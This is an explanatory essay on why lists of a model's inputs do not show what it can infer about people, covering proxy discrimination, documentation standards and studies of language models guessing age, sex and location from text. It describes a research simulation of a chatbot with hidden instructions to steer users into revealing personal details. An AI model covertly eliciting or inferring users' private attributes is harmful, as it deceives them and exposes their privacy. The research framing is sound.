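# Why a list of a model's inputs does not show what the model infers

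## What does a list of a model's inputs disclose?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often work out where people live, how old they are or what they earn from writing that mentions none of these things. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, illustrate this with the sort of comment a person might leave on Reddit under a post about commuting. The writer complains about a "nasty intersection" and about always getting "stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city and no country. When the researchers prompted GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to guess facts about the writer, it answered Melbourne, on the ground that hook turns are a particular habit of that city. (To make one, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left of the junction, waits for the lights to change and then swings across. This keeps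 the tram tracks in the middle of the road clear.)

Suppose the commuter had then asked what information GPT-4 had received about them. The complete and accurate answer would be one comment about traffic. That answer would not include a location, even though GPT-4 had produced one.

People often rely on such answers. When a bank says that sex is not a variable in its credit model, customers take this to mean that the model has no information about their sex. When an app maker says that its app does not collect location, they assume that the company does not know where they are. Statements like these, which describe the data a model receives, are input disclosures. An attribute is a fact about a person, such as age, sex, income or place of residence, and a withheld attribute is one that somebody has deliberately left out of a model's data or deleted from it. Attribute inference means estimating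 an attribute from other data, as GPT-4 did with the hook turn.

### Two kinds of input

Developers build a language model by training it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good, and in the process the model learns a great deal about the world, including things like Melbourne's traffic rules. Further training teaches it to answer questions. After that, the numbers usually stay fixed, and the model works on the inputs it receives when it is used: the user's message and files, the operator's instructions, web pages or records fetched by the surrounding software, and notes from earlier conversations.

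GPT-4 needed both its training data and its run-time input to infer that the writer of the comment lived in Melbourne. The comment contained the phrase "hook turn", and GPT-4 had learned from its training data where drivers make such turns. The fact that the writer lived in Melbourne did not have to be in either source, so complete lists of the training data and the run-time inputs could both have lacked it.

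### The main forms of input disclosure

The oldest form of input list is the feature list. A lender that scores applicants with a statistical model can list the variables, or features, it uses, such as income, debts, repayment history and years at the present address. An employer that ranks job applicants by software can do the same with qualifications and test results. A feature list reveals direct use of an attribute that should not be used, such as race. It also lets an applicant who learns that repayment history counts check that the lender has the history right. But the years a person has spent at one address vary with age, and the name of a school can vary with sex or religion. An input, or a combination of inputs, that varies with a withheld attribute and can stand in for it is a proxy, and a feature list does not mark which of its entries are proxies.

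In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed fuller documentation, in which every dataset comes with an account of why it exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and what it is suitable for. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) sets out the extra questions for data about people: whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or race, whether the data came from the people themselves or through third parties, and whether those people knew about the collection.

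A completed datasheet lets a buyer trace where the data came from and object if the people in it never knew they were included. But it is easy to misread what a datasheet implies about inference. Answering "no" to the question about subpopulations means that the dataset has no gender column, but a model trained on the other columns may still be able to sort people by gender. Many datasheets also give little detail about collection and processing, where they ought to be most useful. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the documentation of public datasets and found that these sections were the least complete, while the section on how to use the data was the most complete.

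In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that trained models come with a model card, a one- or two-page record of the model's intended uses and its performance across groups such as age, sex and skin type. The card should also describe the training data, but they acknowledged that this "may not be possible to provide in practice" and, in that case, asked for minimal information, such as how various factors are distributed in the data.

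The group-by-group results are more useful here than the training-data entry because they concern what a model does. But a difference between groups does not by itself show that the model infers who belongs to them. One of the proposal's two worked examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs. If a program like that missed more smiles on older women, its output would vary with age and sex. This could happen without the program estimating anyone's age, for instance if its developers trained it on too few pictures of older women.

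App privacy labels are short summaries for the general public. In Apple's and Google's app stores, developers declare which categories of data an app collects (location, contacts, health and so on) and what it does with them. Shoppers can compare two apps before installing either, and researchers can check a label against the data the app sends. An app that collects messages but not location can accurately leave the location entry blank, even if a user's messages mention hook turns, a traffic manoeuvre that suggests the user lives in Melbourne.

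Data-protection law in the European Union and elsewhere lets people request a copy of their own data. This copy is far more specific, and can show them an error in their record or reveal that a company holds something they never knowingly gave it. For a chatbot user, it might contain transcripts, account details and stored notes. But it includes only saved records, so it omits any unsaved conclusion that a model reaches while composing a reply.

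Summaries of training content are the newest form of input list, and developers of large language models now produce many of them. The European Union and California both require them. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) says they are intended to let copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers verify whether developers respected their interests. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists more uses. A summary can help people exercise their data-protection rights by showing in one place what a developer scraped from the web and what it took from its own users. It can also help companies that build on a model judge how diverse the data were, and help academics study the harms the data might cause.

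The European summaries cover every stage of training, but their mandatory sections exclude by design any run-time inputs that the model doesn't learn from, such as a comment someone pastes into a chatbot. The European Commission acknowledges in a footnote that run-time data may significantly influence a model's outputs, and it lets developers disclose these data voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a developer discloses when it fills in the template. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Where the template asks for the most relevant web domains, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and government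 resources, but no addresses. It may have used people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs. It filters the training data to reduce personal information.

That last item bears only loosely on attribute inference. Filtering can remove a person's address from the training data, but knowledge of where drivers make hook turns is not personal information about anyone, so a filter for personal information isn't designed to remove it. The summary does not cover what GPT-6 Astra can infer about the people whose text it reads, and the template has no field for it.

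Many of the summaries are also poor by their own standard. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 checks for qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility, and applied them to the only five summaries they could find by 12 January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that publishes such assessments, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 other models that seem to need one but for which the lab could find none. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while one summary from the small French developer Pleias gets an A+ for both. California's first filings were similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes those of OpenAI and Anthropic as broad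 and general.

Summaries with better grades would help a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books, but not the commuter, because even a summary with full marks describes only the model's sources.

### Recoverable, represented, expressed

A list of a model's inputs can show that an attribute is absent from them, but not whether the attribute can be recovered from the listed inputs, whether the model represents it, or whether the model's outputs express it. People often treat these three questions as one, which causes a good deal of confusion about what models "know."

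An attribute is recoverable if the inputs suffice to estimate it. If a lender deletes sex from its application forms but keeps first names, anyone with a table of names by sex can restore most of the deleted column without using the lender's model. Recoverability depends on the data and on what else is known about the world.

An attribute is represented if the model encodes it internally. A language model converts the text it processes into long series of numbers, called activations. Suppose researchers run several thousand product reviews through a model, save the activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them alone whether a reviewer is over fifty. If the probe does well on reviewers who were not in its training data, the model encodes something about age, even though nobody asked it about age and its replies never mention it.

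An attribute is expressed if it appears in the output or affects it. GPT-4's answer, for example, names Melbourne. A chatbot that had read the hook-turn comment and was then asked for ideas for Sunday might suggest a drive down the Great Ocean Road, which starts not far from Melbourne. The user's location would then have affected the answer, even though the answer didn't say where the user lives.

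What can be inferred from an input, what a model encodes and what it states can differ. A small model whose training data lacked the phrase "hook turn" cannot infer the commuter's city from the comment, although a better-informed reader could. A model can also encode an attribute that plays no part in a given answer, or encode it and decline to state it. A stated attribute can be false. Cyclists make hook turns in other Australian cities, so a cyclist in Brisbane could write the same comment and get the same answer, Melbourne.

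Recoverability, representation and expression also require different evidence. Researchers can show that an attribute is recoverable by training any predictor that infers it from the inputs. Showing that the model represents it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models seldom give to outsiders. Outsiders can look for expression by changing the input and comparing the outputs. When a company says that its model does not know its users' ages, it might mean that no age field exists, that age is not recoverable from what users type, that the model does not encode it, or that the model's outputs never mention it. The statement can be true in one of these senses and false in another, and a list of inputs shows only whether there is an age field.

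### Memorised data and inferred attributes

Much of the research on privacy in language models has been about memorisation rather than inference. A model has memorised passages of its training data if it can repeat them word for word, which is a danger if they contain someone's telephone number or medical history. A list of inputs is useful here, since a model cannot recite a document that was in neither its training data nor its prompt. As Staab and colleagues point out, the threat from memorisation is limited to the training data, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it is given, including text written long after training ended.

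In "Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", Mireshghallah and Li (2025) measured how unevenly research covers different privacy risks. They sorted 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each could identify or help prevent. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4%. Another 43.6% concerned the exposure of users' conversations, a category that includes methods for training or running models without collecting everyone's data in one place. Only 5.8% concerned indirect attribute inference, in which a model works out a personal detail from indirect clues, such as where someone lives from their mention of a hook turn.

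The count of about 77 inference papers is approximate. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and in a check of 50 it was right 96% of the time. A 4% error rate over the whole collection would be about 53 papers. The count also depends on how the categories are defined. Mireshghallah and Li file "attribute inference attacks" under training-data leakage, because in much of the older literature that phrase means reconstructing a missing field in a record from the training data. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the difference between 77 papers and roughly 640.

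Much of the 5.8% also concerns an earlier version of the problem. Before 2024, the papers in this category mainly studied how to stop attackers from extracting sensitive attributes from text embeddings, the series of numbers a model converts a text into. Those attackers first had to obtain the embeddings, whereas an attacker now needs only the text and a chatbot.

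## How does a model recover an attribute that was withheld from it?

When someone deletes a column from a dataset, other columns often still contain the same information in another form. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls these redundant encodings. Its appendix, a "catalog of evils", lists ways a company could treat a group unfairly, including discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which the company replaces a direct check for group membership with another test that gives practically the same result. For example, a lender could sort loan applicants by first name instead of by sex.

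Dwork and colleagues described recovering a withheld attribute from other data as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring attributes such as sex and race. The policy fails because many parts of a long record of someone's behaviour contain information about the attribute. In their example, deleting the fields for a gay man's sex and for whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had already found a way to predict this from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

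A model's inputs can encode a withheld attribute without anyone planning it. Dwork and colleagues point out that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers may all be unaware that such an encoding exists. A company can therefore honestly list its model's inputs without knowing which of them, together, encode a person's sex.

### How weak cues add up

Most cues reveal a trait less plainly than a first name does, but Bayes' rule shows how weak cues combine. The odds form of the rule starts with the odds that a person has the trait and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each cue. This ratio is how many times more common the cue is among people with the trait than among people without it.

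Suppose that 10% of an online shop's customers are over seventy, and that the shop has deleted everyone's age. Before anyone looks at a customer's record, the odds that she is over seventy are 1 to 9. Her record shows that she gave a landline number, which customers over seventy do four times as often as others. She pays by cheque, which they do three times as often, and she buys large-print crosswords, which they do five times as often. If the cues are independent within each age group, then:

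odds = (1/9) × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/9

Odds of 60 to 9 equal a probability of 60/69, or about 87%. No single cue comes close to this. The crosswords alone would raise the probability from 10% to only 36%.

Now suppose the shop notices the crosswords and deletes that column too. It has then removed both the attribute and its strongest proxy, but the odds that the customer is over seventy fall only to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%.

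Real cues overlap, which changes the calculation. Suppose the second cue is not a landline number but a record of having bought anything in large print, with the same ratio of 4. Everyone who buys large-print crosswords has bought something in large print, so the broader cue adds nothing once the crosswords are on record. The two cues together have a ratio of 5, not 20, and the probability is 62.5%. Multiplying all three ratios would overstate it. But overlap also makes deletion less effective. If the shop deletes the crosswords column, the broader cue's full ratio of 4 applies and the probability is 57% again. The deletion lowers the probability by about 5 percentage points, compared with 30 when the cues were independent.

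Inputs can also reveal more in combination than they do separately. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language a family speaks at home, which is a much better sign that they are immigrants once you know which country they live in. In the extreme case, one column is a coin flip and another records "same" or "different" according to a rule that combines the flip with a person's sex. Neither column reveals anything about the person's sex alone, so someone who checked them one at a time would pass both, even though together they reveal it exactly.

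### Race from a surname and an address

Researchers in the United States use the same arithmetic to estimate race from only a surname and an address. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* explains that the method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on the racial make-up of each surname's holders with census population counts for small areas. The Census Bureau's 2010 surname list covers about 160,000 names.

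In an example with invented numbers, half of the people with a certain surname are Black, so the odds start at 1 to 1. One of them lives in a neighbourhood whose share of the country's Black population is three times its share of everyone else. That likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability that this person is Black from 50% to 75%. For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood where the ratio is one third, the probability falls to 25%.

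The multiplication assumes that surname and address are independent within a racial group, which is only roughly true. Among Asian Americans, for example, people of Korean descent and people of Indian descent have different surnames and often live in different places, so surname and address provide some of the same information.

The method still works well for large groups. Credit reports in the United States do not record race, so a credit bureau estimated it from surnames and addresses for *Trends in medical debt in the United States*. The study cites concordance statistics of 0.93 for Black and for white borrowers, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers, and 0.95 for Hispanic borrowers. A value of 0.93 for Black borrowers means that if you pick one Black borrower and one borrower who is not Black at random, the method gives the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black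 93% of the time. Machine-learning researchers call this measure the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

An AUC of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of individual labels are right. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* warns that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records, and instead adds the probabilities across a population. The medical-debt study, by contrast, put each borrower in the most probable group. If four people each have a 75% chance of being Black, adding the probabilities gives the expected count of three, while labelling each person counts all four as Black.

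People often use these estimates to uncover discrimination. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) note in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that US law forbids lenders to use race as an input to consumer lending models, and that many companies choose not to ask their customers about it. To check whether such a model treats racial groups differently, an auditor may first have to infer the customers' race.

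### Why training rewards the reconstruction

Statisticians developed the surname method to estimate race. A lender that trains a model to predict defaults isn't trying to estimate race, but its model can end up doing something similar, because training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. If a withheld attribute would help predict defaults, the model makes smaller errors when it puts extra weight on columns that vary with that attribute.

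A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a permitted input X and a withheld attribute S:

Y = X + 2S

X and S are standardised, which means that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. With both available, the best coefficient on X is 1. Now drop S. The best straight-line estimate of S from X is 0.6X, so the best prediction of Y becomes:

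X + 2 × 0.6X = 2.2X

Econometricians call this change omitted-variable bias. In general, the coefficient on the remaining input equals that input's own effect (here 1) plus the missing variable's effect (2) times the slope that links the two (0.6).

Using X to estimate S reduces the model's error. With the coefficient kept at 1, the average squared error would be 4. Raising it to 2.2 cuts the error to 2.56, so any training method that minimises squared error will move towards 2.2, even if nobody intends the model to estimate S. More inputs strengthen the effect. If all the inputs together predict S with a correlation of 0.9, the error falls to 0.76, and if they determine S exactly, deleting S does not increase the error. A feature list would include X in all of these cases, whether or not the model used it to estimate S.

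If S had no effect on Y, the coefficient on X would stay at 1, although models sometimes also learn attributes that are irrelevant to their task. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022), a study of lending law, shows why it also matters what makes an attribute predictive. Race may help to predict default only because it is correlated with something the lender has not measured, such as wealth. Better data on wealth would then make race less useful to the model. But age may bear directly on a borrower's future income, and then better data would mainly help the model to reconstruct age. Gillis argues that a "blind" model could eventually become no different from one that receives the attribute.

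Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show that a model with no gender column can recover gender from application documents when gender helps to predict the scores it is trained on. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions cycle, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. To introduce bias, they added points to the men's scores and subtracted points from the women's, then trained a model to predict the altered scores from the documents. When the average change was 2.5 points in each direction, the top fifth of the model's ranking contained practically no women.

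Models used by lenders do not always fully recover a withheld attribute. Goel (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US lending platform whose model received neither race nor gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women. If it had fully recovered gender and used it to predict repayment, training should have corrected most of that error. The model most likely recovered gender only partly, though the borrowers may also have differed from those in the training data.

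Withholding race from a model can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Gillis gives a simulated example in which ability determines who repays, colleges discriminate against minority applicants, and the lender's only input is college attendance. A race-blind model gives not attending college the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of lending to minority borrowers. A model that received race could give it less weight for them.

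### What researchers have recovered

The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). More than 58,000 American volunteers shared their Facebook Likes (about 170 each on average), demographic details and psychological test results. The Likes formed a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 things a person could have liked. Kosinski and colleagues compressed the columns into 100 components, each a weighted combination of Likes that tend to occur together, and used these components to predict the volunteers' attributes.

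Given two people, one from each group, the model correctly identified which was which in 95% of cases for Black and white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These figures are AUCs, and the task they measure is easier than labelling one person correctly when one group is rare. Many of the useful Likes had no obvious connection to the attribute. A University of Cambridge press release mentions that liking "Curly Fries" was linked to a high IQ. Someone removing revealing Likes by hand would probably not delete that one.

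Some attributes, such as income, are harder to recover. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. Their best predictions from these data alone correlated at 0.43 with actual income, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in income between people.

Ordinary financial records can also reveal withheld attributes. Gillis used data on mortgage applications in Boston to predict two attributes from the remaining columns. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median age and 0.90 for marital status. The columns were mostly traditional lending variables, and Gillis expects the newer kinds of data that lenders now buy to reveal more.

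The obvious response is to delete the proxies along with the attribute. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, tested this on Adult, a widely used US census dataset of about 45,000 people. They first removed sex and marital status, then trained classifiers to predict sex from the remaining columns. The best AUC was 0.94, but those columns included family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife", which makes the result less impressive.

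Their second, much stricter test removed sex, age, race and marital status, along with every column that had a correlation above 0.35 with any of them. Only six columns remained: education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The best AUC for predicting sex was still 0.80. The classifier was right about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "male". The deletions therefore removed much but not all of the information about sex. They also made the data less useful for its original purpose, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The best model's accuracy on that task fell from 87% to 84%.

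Results on the other datasets add little evidence. On a German credit dataset, the best AUC for sex was 0.71, and the best accuracy was 73% against a baseline of 69%, a difference of four people in a test set of 100. Cornacchia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for race on a dataset about crime, but each row describes an area, so the figure does not show that anyone can recover an individual's race.

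Gillis tried the same remedy on the mortgage data, removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it from a model that predicted simulated defaults. The gap between the median predictions for white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close. This is weaker evidence that the model recovered race than a classifier that predicts race, because the two groups could also differ in things that themselves affect default.

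Removing an attribute from text is harder than removing it from a table. Isley and colleagues used a commercial OpenAI model to create text embeddings of the CVs, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters in the master's applications they studied. A simple classifier could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. Some of the documents stated gender directly, as when a letter called the applicant "she". The researchers then used language models to make the documents gender-neutral by obscuring names, pronouns, titles, words like "daughter" and "waitress", and the names of fraternities and sororities. The AUC fell to 0.812. They attribute the remaining predictability to "subtle statistical regularities" in the text.

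### The limit set by the inputs

There is a good argument that input lists do constrain what a model can infer. A model cannot extract more information about a person than its inputs contain. Information theorists call the formal version the data-processing inequality. If a model's output depends on an attribute S only through the input X, then:

I(S; output) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. General knowledge from training is no exception: GPT-4 could not have placed the commuter in Melbourne if the comment had not mentioned a hook turn. (If the training data contain facts about the person in question, those facts count as inputs too.)

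This limit applies to every model, including future ones, so it is stronger than any promise about a model's behaviour. It is also useful when the list of inputs is complete and short and its entries are coarse. If a model receives only the day of the week on which someone parked, it cannot estimate the driver's sex any better than the proportion of women among that day's drivers allows. If it receives only ten yes-or-no answers, it can sort people into at most 1,024 groups.

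This sort of counting soon becomes useless as lists get longer. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers allow about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive, and an entry such as "the user's messages" can contain almost anything. To work out what such inputs reveal, you need their joint distribution with the attribute, or how often each combination of inputs occurs among people with the attribute and among people without it.

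Hardly anyone knows this distribution. For a yes-or-no attribute, the ideal estimate is the proportion of people with exactly the same inputs who have the attribute. Diana and colleagues point out that this proportion generally can't be learned from a sample of practical size. Thirty yes-or-no columns have more than a billion possible combinations, so a sample of a million people would leave at least 99.9% of them empty. They also show that rougher estimates, which need only be right on average across suitable groups, can be enough to train a fair model, but these estimates don't show how much a better model could infer about one person.

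Training a classifier can show that an attribute is recoverable, but it cannot prove that the attribute is unrecoverable, because a better classifier might succeed. On the German credit data, a neural network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.51, which is close to guessing, while another standard method reached 0.71 from the same columns. An auditor who had tried only the neural network might have concluded that sex was not recoverable.

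A company that never collected the attribute also has nothing to check a classifier's guesses against. It could borrow figures from elsewhere, but the link between an input and an attribute varies from place to place. Tschantz imagines an input that correlates strongly with a sensitive attribute in the United States and in Atlanta, but not at all in the world as a whole or in the state of Georgia. Whether that input reveals anything about the attribute depends on where the company's customers live.

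### What counts as proxy discrimination?

Since deleting an attribute is not enough, regulators and companies often talk about excluding proxies. In 2019 the US housing department proposed that lenders could defend an algorithm by showing that none of its inputs were "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes such as race. The department dropped the proposal from its final rule the next year, as Gillis recounts. Such a rule has to define a proxy, and Tschantz found that researchers, lawyers and officials do so in quite different ways.

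The loosest definition of a proxy requires only a correlation. If postcodes vary with race, a postcode is a proxy for race, even in a model that ignores postcodes. Almost every column would qualify to some degree. Tschantz objects that this definition also includes a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is more common in some racial groups than in others. It seems odd to call the test a stand-in for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

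Other definitions require more than correlation. Datta and colleagues require the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is a proxy for sex. The locker number is not a proxy under this definition, because it reveals the room, and therefore the person's sex, but a person's sex does not reveal their locker number. Kilbertus and colleagues require the attribute to come before the proxy in a chain of causes. Tschantz's counterexample is an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills and asks applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping trolleys. The question works as a proxy even though willingness and low bills both result from good health and neither causes the other.

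These definitions concern what an input could reveal, but proxy discrimination normally also requires the model to use that input. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has a policy of bringing a case only when the final decisions also disadvantage a protected group. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz consider an input discriminatory if it is useful at least partly because of its link to the protected group. The sickle-cell test would not be discriminatory by this standard, because it predicts the disease whatever the patient's race. Some definitions also depend on intention. Under these, an employer discriminates by proxy when it selects one group in order to reach another.

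Prince and Schwarcz's definition is probably the closest to what people object to, but it is hard to apply. A postcode, for example, correlates with race, but also with local house prices, which affect whether borrowers default. Gillis argues that in most cases nobody can separate these two sources of information. The formula above could separate them (1 for the input's own effect and 1.2 for the attribute it replaced) only because the example specified exactly what determined Y, and no lender knows exactly what determines default.

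A lender that says it uses no proxies for race may mean that it removed the inputs most correlated with race, or only that nobody chose an input because of its link to race. Under the loosest definition of a proxy, the claim would be false for nearly every lender. Tschantz concludes that any attempt to precisely define and eliminate proxy discrimination would have to use an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification.

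## How well do language models infer who wrote a text and where they live?

In 2021, researchers who catalogued the risks of language models warned that a model might correctly infer private facts about someone who is not in its training data, using correlations learned from data about other people. A user's messages might be enough to predict their gender, race, sexual orientation, income or religion. The researchers classed this as an anticipated risk and called for more analysis of how likely it was.

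Two years later, Staab and colleagues, who came up with the hook-turn comment, provided much of the missing evidence by testing nine language models on the writing of real Reddit users. Later studies of the subject routinely start from theirs.

### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues randomly selected 520 public profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. Many of these forums were devoted to a particular city, state or country. Two members of the research team read all the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and current location. The team did not hire workers for this because it did not want to give them strangers' personal details.

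The labellers also rated each label for certainty and hardness, on scales from 1 to 5. At hardness 1, the writer nearly states the fact, for instance by comparing life as a PhD student with their earlier master's degree. At hardness 3, a writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, so a reader can calculate their age. At hardness 5, a writer mentions a baptism and then being pushed around some ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The description of the ruins points to Athens. The researchers invented these examples to resemble the real comments. The labellers could use a search engine for the two hardest levels.

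The models received the comments without the forum names and had no web access. The researchers scored their guesses on the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of these, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Smaller models did worse. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

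GPT-4 was most accurate at inferring sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), followed by location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). These figures aren't directly comparable. The model chose relationship status from four options but had to name a place for location, so its 86.2% on location is arguably more impressive. An age counted as correct if it was within five years. The income figure is based on only 40 labels.

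Labelling the profiles by hand took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times as fast and 100 times as cheap. It ran eight processes at once, but a single process would still have been about 30 times as fast as a person. GPT-4 also needed no preparation, whereas Kosinski and colleagues had to collect volunteers' data before they could predict traits from Facebook Likes.

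The models might have seen these comments in training and remembered something about their authors. To check, Staab and colleagues gave several of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The close matches were things like well-known jokes and the addresses of popular websites, so the models had probably not memorised the comments.

### What the 85.5% measures

Human labellers read the same profiles as GPT-4, so the score covers only attributes that a person could infer. The 520 profiles and eight attributes made 4,160 possible labels. The labellers were certain enough about 1,066 of these (26%), and GPT-4 got 85.5% of them right. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown. It might have picked up cues that the labellers missed, or it might have guessed badly. Someone who asks GPT-4 for all eight attributes of a stranger can't tell which guesses are about attributes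 that a human labeller would also have been certain enough to label.

The labels are also judgements. If a labeller assumes that a user who writes about knitting is a woman, and GPT-4 gives the same answer, that answer counts as correct even if the user is a man. Two labellers independently covered about a quarter of the dataset and agreed on 222 of 246 labels. Most of their disagreements were small, such as Boston versus Massachusetts. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222 agreed labels, so doubtful labels may explain some of its errors elsewhere. But agreement between labellers does not rule out a stereotype they both share.

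The task was made harder for the models because, unlike the labellers, they could not see which forum each comment came from. The labellers inferred 51 of the labels only from forum names like r/Houston. GPT-4 got many of these right from the comments alone.

The results by attribute also lack a majority-class baseline, the accuracy obtained by always guessing the most common answer. A smaller test in the same paper avoids this problem and does not rely on labellers' judgement. It used 1,900 Twitter users whose gender the dataset recorded, from a collection with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90% of them. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82% on a different sample of the same kind. The Twitter result is better evidence than the 97.8% on Reddit, though it covers only one attribute.

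Staab and colleagues did not release the profiles, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't run newer models on them. *SPARC* (2026) describes substitutes that others have since built, such as SynthPAI, a public set of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes inference from text as well established, but notes that the supporting studies use scraped or synthetic text, with labels that come from either the writers themselves or a model. Tests against what people report about themselves better show how often the guesses are wrong.

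### Anonymised comments and a nosy chatbot

Anonymising a text means removing or rewriting whatever identifies a person or reveals their attributes. To anonymise the Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool that detects names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. They set it to remove even doubtful cases. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%.

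The tool worked best where the writer had practically stated the answer. Across the five attributes in this test, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points at hardness 1, from 85% to 44%, and by 14 points at hardness 3, from 78% to 64%. The paper reports a drop of 8 points at hardness 5, but only 13 labels qualified for the test at that level, so the drop amounts to a single label. The contrast between hardness 1 and hardness 3 is more reliable, and it makes sense. The hook-turn comment, for example, contains no name, place or number, so a tool of this kind would find nothing in it to delete. Researchers have since tried having language models rewrite whole comments.

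The researchers also simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to steer conversations towards revealing the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played the chatbot. It also played the users, based on 20 invented profiles, because testing this on real people would have been unethical. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

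The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts in an obvious way, but also to be specific and to make their replies strongly reflect their profiles, which real people have no reason to do. The experiment shows that someone could have built such a chatbot in 2023, but it gives much less evidence about how well the chatbot would have worked on real people.

When asked to infer personal attributes from the Reddit comments, the models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so they may have come from a filter that wasn't meant to block this kind of inference.

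### Dating profiles

*Language Models Model Us* (2024) describes a similar experiment that checked the model's guesses against what people had said about themselves. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, to classify users of the dating site OkCupid from essays they had written in 2012. The essays were about 300 words each, and most of the tests used 300 profiles.

GPT-3.5 identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its accuracy was 82% for ethnicity (baseline 60%) and 79% for whether the writer had a college education (baseline 56%). Removing profiles that contained words indicating the writer's gender barely changed its accuracy for gender. On a separate set of student essays, which were on fixed topics and not about the students themselves, accuracy for gender was about 80%.

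For age, GPT-3.5 predicted only whether the writer was over 30, and it was right 66% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. For sexual orientation it was right 67% of the time, while always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. If 93% of the writers were straight, GPT-3.5 wrongly labelled at least 26 straight people as gay or bisexual for every 100 writers. A list of gay and bisexual users compiled from its answers would have consisted mostly of straight people.

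The model's probabilities contained some information about orientation. After the researchers adjusted them to match how often each answer was true, the probabilities predicted orientation better than the overall proportions did. But picking the most likely label for each person was still only 70% accurate.

### Profiles from adverts

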